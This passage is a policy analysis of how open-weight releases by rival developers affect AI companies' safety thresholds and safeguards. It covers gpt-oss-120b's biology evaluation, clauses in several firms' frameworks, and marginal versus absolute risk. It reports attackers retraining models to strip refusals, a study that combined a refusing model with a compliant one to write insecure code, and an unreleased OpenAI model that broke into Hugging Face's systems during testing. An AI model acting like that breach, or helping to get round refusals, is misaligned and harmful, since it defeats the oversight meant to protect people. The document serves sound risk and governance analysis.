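This probably matters little to an attacker with a million dollars, who can rent seven cards as easily as one. But High capability in biology concerns novices, and a novice is more likely to use a retrained model that someone else has put online. They may have practical access to a model that runs on a single card but not to a trillion-parameter model. The comparison also neglects gpt-oss's errors, which may make it less useful to a novice who can't tell which instructions are wrong. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78 per cent of a set of short factual questions, slightly more than o4-mini.

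The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. OpenAI used a version that never refuses, which assumes that an attacker could already get o3's full ability through the hosted service. An outside reviewer suggested counting the closed models' refusals as failures, to see how far open models would fill the gap. OpenAI declined because its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of these tests, so the exercise would have revealed little about real malicious requests. That is a reasonable answer about the tests, but it also means they cannot establish how much of o3's ability was available to attackers, whom OpenAI could monitor and ban.

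OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with whichever Chinese model did best on each test. Kimi K2 was the closest rival on tacit knowledge and DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI reports that no single open model was consistently ahead. An attacker can download all three Chinese models, so comparing against the best one on each test is defensible. But the highest of several noisy scores is biased upward. If the three models were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the bias would be about 2.5 points, not much less than the lead SecureBio measured.

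### The baseline moved during the assessment

DeepSeek R1-0528 was the most capable open-weight model available when SecureBio did its work. Alibaba then released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both partway through its comparison. SecureBio had already finished, so OpenAI tested the two models itself and concluded that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss-120b. The "0528" in DeepSeek's version number stands for 28 May, so the baseline changed within the ten weeks before OpenAI's release.

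Anyone could download the two new models by August, so OpenAI could hardly have ignored them. But in the model card, OpenAI attributes its answer to the second question to these models, which it says had advanced so far that gpt-oss-120b did not significantly advance the state of the art. SecureBio, the only outside group that measured gpt-oss-120b against a Chinese model, had found gpt-oss-120b ahead.

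Whether the answer would have been different with DeepSeek alone depends on how large a lead OpenAI would consider significant (d in the small model), which it never stated. If d was 10 points on SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss-120b passed comfortably from the start, and the newcomers made no difference. If d was 2 points, it would have failed in early July and passed in August without any change to the model, so a developer that narrowly fails a relative test can sometimes pass it by waiting a few weeks.

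### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its retraining method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory errors, and a troubleshooting test that no model could have seen before.

METR published its own account of the review in October 2025. It had made 17 of the recommendations and reports that OpenAI counted 9 of them as adopted, although the figures in METR's table add up to 8. METR judged that OpenAI fully carried out five of the six urgent ones and partly carried out the sixth. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could implement within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the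 account. METR reports making one material edit at OpenAI's request, which removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, and says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI only partly carried out one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. It replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

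This is a serious gap, because the verdict was sensitive to details. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, leaving ProtocolQA as the only one it had not passed. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria as a poor match for real laboratory work, but OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique safety signal. The choice of expert baseline also mattered. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63 per cent and none scored above the experts' consensus of 80 per cent, so whether the models beat the experts depends on which mark OpenAI uses. The model card gives the 54 per cent mark on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus, while the paper gives it as the 80th-percentile expert's score.

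A fixed cap is useful to outsiders only if they can tell whether a model has exceeded it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed the tests, concluded that the retrained model was below High capability. It may well have been right, but outsiders cannot reproduce the judgement from the published scores or check next time that OpenAI has kept the same threshold.

### Small steps and large numbers

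Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss small, but advised developers to consider absolute risk too. They warned that if developers considered only marginal risk, a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to High, or to Critical, the level above it, "even without any clear step change improvements". They added that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

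Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the two-part test was the right rule for a company that insists on publishing weights, "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing". He accepted that matching a danger someone else has already created does not make things much worse. But he doubted that gpt-oss-120b had merely matched it, because one of OpenAI's charts seemed to him to show a potentially substantial jump. He thought OpenAI had made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model and published it because it was better than what was already available, but not too much better, and that this process could then repeat.

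He also conceded that one company's restraint would achieve little if Meta and the Chinese developers published regardless, and that a rule of "no better at all" would have to be a norm for everyone. He called the release a huge mistake mainly because he expected Chinese developers to learn from the model and use it to train their own. If he was right, OpenAI's release would itself help raise the baseline for the next one.

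In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed that releasing gpt-oss would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. He still thought the release would save more lives than it took in the longer term, and he tentatively supported it. He expected it to help safety research, including Redwood's own, but the expected deaths made him reluctant to endorse it strongly.

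The figure of 2,000 deaths is an expected value, so it could reflect a small chance of a much larger disaster, such as a 1 in 5,000 chance of an attack that kills 10 million people. Greenblatt did not show how he arrived at it, so it is best treated as a rough personal judgement. It is already a marginal estimate, and he wrote that it would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer or if the others were always at least as careful. A risk can therefore be small compared with existing risks and still be large by any ordinary standard. A relative test with no stated limit in lives or probabilities does not separate such a risk from one that is small in absolute terms.

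Greenblatt estimated about a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect count as having High capability in biology, and a 35 per cent chance for o3. He agreed that OpenAI's tests gave strong evidence that gpt-oss-120b was not much better than other open models, but did not think they ruled out High capability. He considered the overall level of risk more relevant to avoiding a race to the bottom than the comparison with other open models.

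Some people who replied to him were less worried. One commenter thought that OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on standard tests, that it did worse than o4-mini and the largest Qwen models on less familiar ones, and that it therefore posed almost no risk. Another, with laboratory experience, doubted that any written test measures skills such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. The first objection would lower the estimates of both absolute and marginal risk, while the second mainly makes both more uncertain.

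### Did the relative test decide anything?

There is no evidence that the comparison with foreign models changed OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b. By OpenAI's account, the model was below the fixed cap and close in capability to models people could already download, so either a fixed cap or a relative rule alone would have permitted the release. If a model has to pass both tests, the relative one can change the outcome only when the model fails it, and gpt-oss-120b passed.

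It is not known whether a different answer would have stopped the release, as Mowshowitz's condition requires. In the original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues stated that their results, which included both comparisons, "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the later version, for the 2026 ICLR conference, omits the decision and says instead that the results led the researchers to believe that the net new harm was limited.

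The case is still some evidence that foreign releases raise the limit. OpenAI counted Chinese models in its baseline, updated that baseline as new ones appeared, and cited the newest as a reason why its own model added little. This fits the first two premises in practice, at least for biology. The fourth premise, that the developer has no fixed cap, appears not to have held, since OpenAI also tested against its High capability threshold. Chinese releases could therefore have expanded what OpenAI allowed itself to publish only below High. Little room remained there in biology, as OpenAI had already begun to treat its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025, a few weeks before the gpt-oss release.

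The gpt-oss documents do not establish whether OpenAI would publish a model that reaches High capability after retraining but is no more dangerous than a Chinese model already widely downloaded. The answer to OpenAI's first question would count against publication, while the answer to its second would count in favour. Much would depend on the Preparedness Framework's clause about marginal risk.

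## Clauses in company safety frameworks that adjust to other developers

gpt-oss-120b stayed below High capability, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to publish a dangerous model that merely matched someone else's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause for cases of roughly that kind, and other companies have comparable ones. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted at least six that compared the company's models with those of competitors, openly or by implication.

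Some of these clauses affect whether a company rates its model as dangerous, and others affect how strongly it must protect a model with that rating. If the company does not rate the model as dangerous, the cap no longer prevents it from publishing the weights. If it does, it can publish them only after reducing its required safeguards to the few that remain in the published weights.

| Company and version | Trigger | What the clause permits | Conditions in the clause |
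|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival reaches High or Critical without comparable safeguards | Weaker safeguards | Little added risk, public notice, more protection than the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Weaker safeguards | Acknowledge the total risk, press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models are about as capable and have weaker security | Weaker security | None |
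| Meta, February 2025 | The harm could happen without Meta's model | No "critical" rating | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models, give similar help | A lower capability rating | None, but it is one factor among several |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools give similar help | No dangerous rating | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since started to rewrite or replace their clauses. The other four rows show the 2025 wording, which those companies may have revised.

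### OpenAI: weaker safeguards if a rival has none

OpenAI's clause lets it lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as biology if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The framework does not quantify a meaningful increase. Its first version, from 2023, had no such clause.

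In biology, a foreign model cannot change OpenAI's rating of its own model, only what OpenAI does about that rating. This is because the High threshold is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, a pre-AI baseline. The cyber threshold is less clear, because it covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks and gives no date. A fixed baseline seems more likely there too, since OpenAI says that it tracks only dangers that were out of reach with existing tools, and again gives 2021 as its example. But someone could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once a downloadable model has removed it.

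OpenAI can also take rivals' models into account under weaker conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers four things, including the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. To assess that risk, it reviews "any public evidence" of those companies' safeguards, which is a lower standard than rigorous confirmation, and the framework does not require a public announcement. OpenAI could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival without formally using the marginal-risk clause.

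Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". The clause is narrower than this report suggests, since it lowers the required safeguards but does not approve a release. Fortune was right, however, that OpenAI had dropped its earlier limit. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may release a model rated High with sufficient safeguards, whatever its rivals do. A rival's behaviour can only reduce the safeguards that count as sufficient.

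### Could OpenAI publish weights and stay more protective?

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's hosted model scores 80. A Chinese developer then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, whose safeguards score 2 because anyone can remove them. This condition only requires OpenAI to stay above 2, so OpenAI could lower its hosted model's score to 3. Only the condition about overall risk could stop it sooner. A foreign open-weight release therefore gives OpenAI more room to weaken a hosted service's safeguards than almost any other event.

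Publishing weights is much harder to justify. The framework treats a release of weights as a change that requires a new assessment, and it lists three types of safeguard against malicious users: refusals that withstand attempts to get around them, monitoring, and limiting access to trusted people. None of these works once the weights are public, so OpenAI's open-weight model would also score about 2, matching the Chinese model but not exceeding it. If the Chinese developer had instead hosted its model behind a poor filter that scored 30, an open-weight release could not comply.

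OpenAI would have to find a safeguard that still works after the model's weights are released. The best candidate is probably keeping dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI doesn't need the clause if this filtering keeps a retrained model below High, and if the model still reaches High, the filtering has failed against the attacker OpenAI assumes in its tests, who has a million-dollar budget.

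In an intermediate case, the filtering might fail against that attacker but still stop someone with only a few hundred dollars to spend. OpenAI could then truthfully claim to be more protective than a developer whose safeguards can be removed in minutes. The advantage would last until one capable team retrained the model and put the result online, as Tse and colleagues expect.

OpenAI could also give the weights to vetted users first. That protects people until the wider release, but Z.AI did the same with GLM-5.3, so OpenAI would have to wait longer or vet more strictly to do better. A licence that forbids misuse would be easy to add but would not stop an attacker.

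How much the clause restricts OpenAI depends on whether "more protective" refers to the effort put into safeguards or to how well they work. If it refers to effort, OpenAI could add stronger refusal training, call the model better protected and publish it. But the framework elsewhere requires OpenAI to measure how well each safeguard works, which supports the second reading. On that reading, the clause nearly rules out an open-weight release of a High model, even if a Chinese developer has already published one.

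### OpenAI's rewrite since August 2026

The April 2025 Preparedness Framework remained in use well into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and the company had evidence that another upcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical capability in cyber. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) does not mention the marginal-risk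 clause, so it is unclear whether the clause will survive.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and linked to the April 2025 version of its framework. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it evidently did not do so in time. By 28 September, OpenAI was working on a framework to codify new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under that framework, the company would document the case for safety before continuing a frontier training run.

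Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pause development at the Critical level, and that the rating led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks, its first pause for safety reasons. This is some evidence that OpenAI will act on a fixed threshold even when it is expensive. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because a company that withholds weights after a rival has published has to keep withholding them, whereas a pause in training can be temporary.

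The newer safeguards also do little to protect an open release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers alignment training, sandboxes, blocking and monitoring. Only the alignment training would remain in published weights, and attackers can retrain the model to undo it.

### Anthropic: from an emergency exception to a general policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Williams and colleagues cite the policy's example, in which a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it.

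In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause, which was still in place in May 2025. The clause applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

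Under the 2023 clause, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions to help prevent a catastrophe, while the clause in place from 2024 let it loosen them because they would no longer prevent much harm. The later clause could also apply before the rival's model existed, since Anthropic only had to think that the rival was about to pass a threshold.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The policy no longer has a clause for lowering the required safeguards in response to a rival, because Anthropic no longer promises unconditionally to meet the standard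 that such a clause would lower.

Anthropic now makes any comparison with rivals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how much the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, but if the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is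 limited.

These procedures are stricter than OpenAI's clause, but unlike that clause, they don't require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival. An outsider could learn from a Risk Report that the total risk was high and that Anthropic was going ahead anyway.

An appendix contains commitments that depend on competitors in the opposite direction. They cover "highly capable" models, meaning models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed them. A single careless competitor is enough to switch off the second commitment, and a competitor close behind could switch off the first. A foreign laboratory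 could do either without publishing any weights. (Anthropic adds that it may still pause in other cases, and would strongly consider doing so.)

The rewrite was controversial. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. The old policy had included an exception concerning rivals since 2024, and the rewrite made that exception the general approach. Anthropic therefore overstates how firm the old policy was when it describes it as a commitment to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable "without regard to" what other developers did.

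Under Anthropic's policy, a foreign release would not obviously allow the company to publish its own weights. For models that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or strengthen its current protections whatever other developers do. These protections include filters on the model's use, access controls and security against theft of the weights, none of which Anthropic could keep after publishing the weights. For new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the policy suggests judging a model against a baseline world that has only the best AI of 2023, so newer foreign models would not weaken the threshold.

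### Google DeepMind: weaker security for the weights

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, did not compare the company's models with competitors'. In February 2025 the company added that it might adopt its safety measures only if others in the field adopted similar ones. It replaced that line with a narrower version in September 2025. It wrote that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them, and that it might lower a model's security level if public models were not "meaningfully different" in capability and had weaker security.

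Security here mainly means protecting the weights from theft. If a thief can download an equally capable Chinese model, stealing Google's gains the thief little, so the argument for expensive security is weaker. This does not permit publication, because a poorly guarded model is still available only to people who break in. But the reasoning is the same as in premise 1, and a developer that believed theft would do no harm would find it hard to explain why publishing the weights would be harmful.

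The September 2025 version also explicitly covers open release. Google DeepMind might adjust the security level if it judged that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks. This is an alternative to the comparison with public models, so the company could publish without citing a rival's model. A foreign release would still help justify the decision by making the added risk look smaller.

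### Meta: harm that only one model makes possible

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that model. This test affects the model's rating, so it matters for both open-weight and hosted models.

Suppose Meta's list has three scenarios, which require levels of 60, 75 and 90 on the scale of dangerous capability from the small model introduced earlier. If the best model available elsewhere is at 50, a Meta model at 60 is critical. Then a foreign developer publishes a model at 62. The first scenario can now happen without Meta, so it can't make any later Meta model critical, however much better that model is at that kind of attack. Meta's ceiling rises to just below 75. A foreign model at 76 would raise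 it to just below 90, and one at 90 would remove it until Meta adds a new scenario.

A relative rule with d = 4 would have stopped Meta at 66 after the first foreign release. The unique-enablement test lets Meta go to 74, because the test doesn't limit how far a model may exceed the one that already enables the scenario.

The test is also poorly suited to probabilities. Suppose a foreign model gives a scenario a 10 per cent chance of happening, and Meta's model would raise this to 30 per cent. Meta's model triples the chance, but on a strict reading it is not critical, because the scenario could happen without it. Meta could instead ask how likely it is that the scenario, if it happened, would not have happened without its model. Here the probability is 20 out of 30, or two-thirds, so a rule that treated anything above one-half as unique enablement would count the model as critical. Williams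 and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Two developers could even publish at the same time and both pass, because if either model alone is enough for the attack, neither is necessary for it. Williams and colleagues discuss a similar legal problem, in which a worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five operators liable.

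Meta could avoid much of this by describing its scenarios more narrowly, because the level of detail in the list can decide whether a foreign release changes anything. For example, a novice may already be able to make a known pathogen with a foreign model that needs a rack of graphics cards, but that may not yet be possible if the scenario specifies a model that runs on a laptop.

### Microsoft and Amazon: help beyond what is available

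To determine whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level, Microsoft's framework of February 2025 considers how much help the model gives beyond "currently available" tools, including open-weight models. The baseline therefore changes as new tools are released. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft doesn't have to show that the other developer was careless, because any available open-weight model counts. Microsoft also considers system safeguards and conditions in society, so a foreign release alone need not lower a model's rating.

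Amazon tests whether a model provides "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, for both weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking. The wording does not specify whether existing tools include other companies' models. If they do, a strong enough open-weight model could keep Amazon's next model from reaching the threshold.

The companies' clauses can also affect one another. If a Chinese release removed a scenario from Meta's test and Meta then published a stronger model, Microsoft would count Meta's weights as an available tool, and OpenAI could treat Meta as a developer without comparable safeguards. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility about Meta because Meta also weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. All of this could happen with every company following its existing framework.

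### Why companies want these clauses

OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar reasons in 2025: strict measures by one company can reduce the total risk only slightly if another developer offers the same dangerous capability without safeguards. In the earlier hypothetical example of yearly attack risk, perfect safeguards on the new model would remove only a sixteenth of the total. Google DeepMind made the related point about industry-wide adoption, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not explain their approach in detail.

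Anthropic's 2026 policy adds a strategic reason for adjusting to other developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

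This second argument gives little support to publishing weights, because a company can stay at the frontier, do safety research and sell its models without letting anyone download them. Only the first argument, that one more unprotected model adds little risk, applies to open release.

Cost is probably a motive too, although Williams and colleagues found that no framework gave it as one in 2025. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed, which is a large handicap if rivals do without it. But Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. They also note that a company may increase its legal liability if it recognises a risk, introduces a safeguard and later weakens it because a competitor has none. The company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

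### GovAI's three steps of verification

Williams and colleagues think the companies' reasoning is intuitively sensible but that its factual basis is very hard to establish. To establish it, a company would have to complete three steps.

1. Determine that the other model has passed the capability threshold.
2. Determine that the other developer lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Determine that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

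A company is likely to err by overrating the rival's model at the first step and underrating its protection at the second. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and testing a model from outside may not reveal them all. Two companies may also get the same protection by different methods, so a missing filter does not prove that a model is unprotected. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. Competitive pressure encourages both mistakes because each gives a company a reason to spend less on safety.

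If a company got each of the three steps right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

This objection is strongest when the rival hosts its model. The first two steps are much easier with a foreign open-weight model because a company can test it directly. If each of those steps were 95 per cent reliable and the third stayed at 80 per cent, the company would be right about 72 per cent of the time, and most of the remaining errors would come from the third step.

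Under such a clause, the company must first decide how large an increase in risk is "meaningful", in OpenAI's wording, or "small", in Anthropic's. It must then work out which safeguards it can relax, and by how much, without exceeding that amount. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would do any of these steps. For misuse, how far a company can relax its safeguards depends on whether attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from having both.

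## Whether one more comparable model adds risk

Premise 1 rests on the factual belief that a model which only matches an existing one does little extra harm. The conditions that Williams and colleagues set for misuse are relevant to that belief.

A criminal group that has already downloaded the best Chinese open-weight model and removed its refusals gains nothing when a Western company publishes an equally capable one. Other people may gain a good deal. Security teams can run the new model on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities, and outside researchers can check the developer's claims against the model's behaviour. Tse and colleagues list both among the benefits of open weights. If a release adds no risk and helps many people, withholding it is a waste. This substitution argument is strong when applied to skilled attackers.

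Even if a second comparable model adds no risk, that alone does not justify releasing it, because defenders can download the Chinese model too. If a second model is useless to attackers who already have the first, it should be equally useless to defenders, unless the two models are interchangeable for attackers but not for everyone else.

A comparable Western model could help legitimate users more than attackers. A hospital or a ministry may refuse to run Chinese software, while a criminal group won't care where a model comes from. Researchers who study how models work internally can learn more from two models than from one. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie a large share of applications, a single flaw can cause failures in many places at once. A second model from a different developer might reduce that dependence. But if the new model's main attraction is that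 it is cheaper to run or easier to adapt, attackers benefit too.

### Which attacker already has a substitute

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had later gone ahead without that help. The wider effort ran Chinese models on its own machines and appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One company's refusal probably only inconvenienced an organisation like that.

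The case is also weak evidence against substitution. The organisation had local models, but this user still used ChatGPT, so the two were presumably not interchangeable for every purpose.

A well-staffed state operation is also close to the ideal case for the argument. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, money and how long they will keep working on a plan. "Attackers already have this" may be true of the top tier but false of the bottom one, so a developer that relies on this claim should specify which attackers it means.

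### Awareness, switching and combination

Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which misuse risk would stay the same if a company lowered its safeguards to match those of a rival with an equally capable model. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Publishing weights is an extreme way of lowering safeguards, so the same conditions apply to it, though not to the same degree.

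Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, because information about dangerous capabilities is often not public. Some will choose a famous model that is less useful to them. If the owner of that model weakens its safeguards, those attackers become more likely to succeed, even though the best capability available has not changed. A professional hacker probably hears about a leading Chinese release within days. Someone who has only heard of ChatGPT may miss it but might well notice weights released by OpenAI.

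Williams and colleagues think switching models is probably easy in most cases, but relatively hard for someone moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model. This supports the substitution argument if both models are open and about the same size, because anyone who can run one can usually run the other. But it weakens the case of a company that removes the protections from a hosted chatbot and cites a downloadable Chinese model as its reason.

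The evidence on combining models starts with *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which paired a strong hosted model that refused harmful requests with a weaker open model that usually complied but lacked skill. The strong model did the difficult parts, which looked harmless, and the weak model did the easy, harmful ones. On one task, writing software with a deliberate security hole, the pair that gained most succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while either model alone succeeded about 3 per cent of the time or less. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because far stronger models have replaced the ones it used.

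The experiment shows that testing one model in isolation can miss a danger, but it is weaker evidence about two equally capable open-weight models. In the experiment, each model had something the other lacked. Jones and colleagues point out that an attacker gains nothing from having several copies of one model instead of a single copy. Once an attacker has removed the refusals from two equally skilled models, the pair no longer consists of a strong, unwilling model and a weak, willing one. Even in the experiment, the gains were uneven. One open model that succeeded a quarter of the time by itself gained only 6 points from the strongest partner, while another with a similar starting score doubled its success rate.

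Research suggests that models from different companies are becoming more alike, at least in their mistakes, though they could still have different strengths. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors grow more similar as the models improve, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among more accurate models. If two models get stuck at the same step of an attack, having both doesn't help an attacker get past that step.

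Real attackers do use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. A group writing phishing emails in Chinese asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, though OpenAI could not confirm that the group did so. Combining models is most useful when they do different jobs, as in the video case. Two general-purpose open models of equal strength probably add less to each other than the low rating from Williams and colleagues implies, unless one is clearly better at some part of the attack.

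### A smaller or cheaper model of equal skill

Two models can have the same test scores but very different costs. On some tests, gpt-oss-120b matched much larger Chinese models. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, who can afford to run and retrain them. An equally skilled model that fits on one graphics card gives attackers with fewer resources the same ability, so more people have it even though the most dangerous capability available is unchanged.

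A lower price also helps attackers who could already run the larger model. Suppose each attempt to break into a system has a 1 per cent chance of success, and an attacker can afford 10 attempts with the larger model. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the earlier ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 per cent. An equally skilled model at a tenth of the price would allow 100 attempts and raise that chance to 63 per cent. The two models would score the same on a test that measured success per attempt.

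The difference in running costs may not last. Other people can compress the larger model or train a smaller one on its answers, in which case the new release only makes a cheaper model available sooner. Novices can also rent access to a large model instead of buying hardware. Still, a developer that calls its model "comparable" to a Chinese one should compare what the two cost to run as well as what they can do.

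### Harms that grow with use

The harms discussed so far depend mainly on the best model a given attacker can get. Other harms depend on how many people use a model, and the substitution argument is much weaker for these.

Tools for making fake sexual images of real people existed long before late December 2025, when users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. It produced 4.4 million images in total over those days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

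The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) cites a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from Grok, compared with an average of 79 an hour for the other top five websites for such content. These images hurt the people in them, and the existence of older tools did not reduce that harm.

Grok is a hosted product, and much of its effect came from being free, easy to use and part of a large social network. An open-weight model has no such audience until someone builds it into a popular app. But X could reduce the number of images by restricting image generation to paying users, and a developer has no equivalent control once it has published a model's weights.

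More use doesn't always bring proportionally more harm. In the influence operations that OpenAI studied, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the posting account seemed to matter more than the text. If an operation lacks an audience, another model that writes good posts will not help it much.

Accidents are a clearer case. Williams and colleagues expect harms such as bad health advice to increase as more people are exposed to a risky model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

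The other numbers in this example are invented. A Western company publishes an open-weight model that exactly matches a Chinese one, and apps built on it attract 10 million weekly users. Each week, 0.15 per cent of them show these signs. Apps that run on either open model give a dangerous reply to 5 per cent of these people, compared with 1 per cent for a hosted service with extra safeguards.

| What the users had before | Users | Users at risk each week | Dangerous replies before | Dangerous replies after |
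|---|---|---|---|---|
| An app on the Chinese model | 4 million | 6,000 | 300 | 300 |
| The hosted service | 3 million | 4,500 | 45 | 225 |
| No chatbot | 3 million | 4,500 | 0 | 225 |
| All | 10 million | 15,000 | 345 | 750 |

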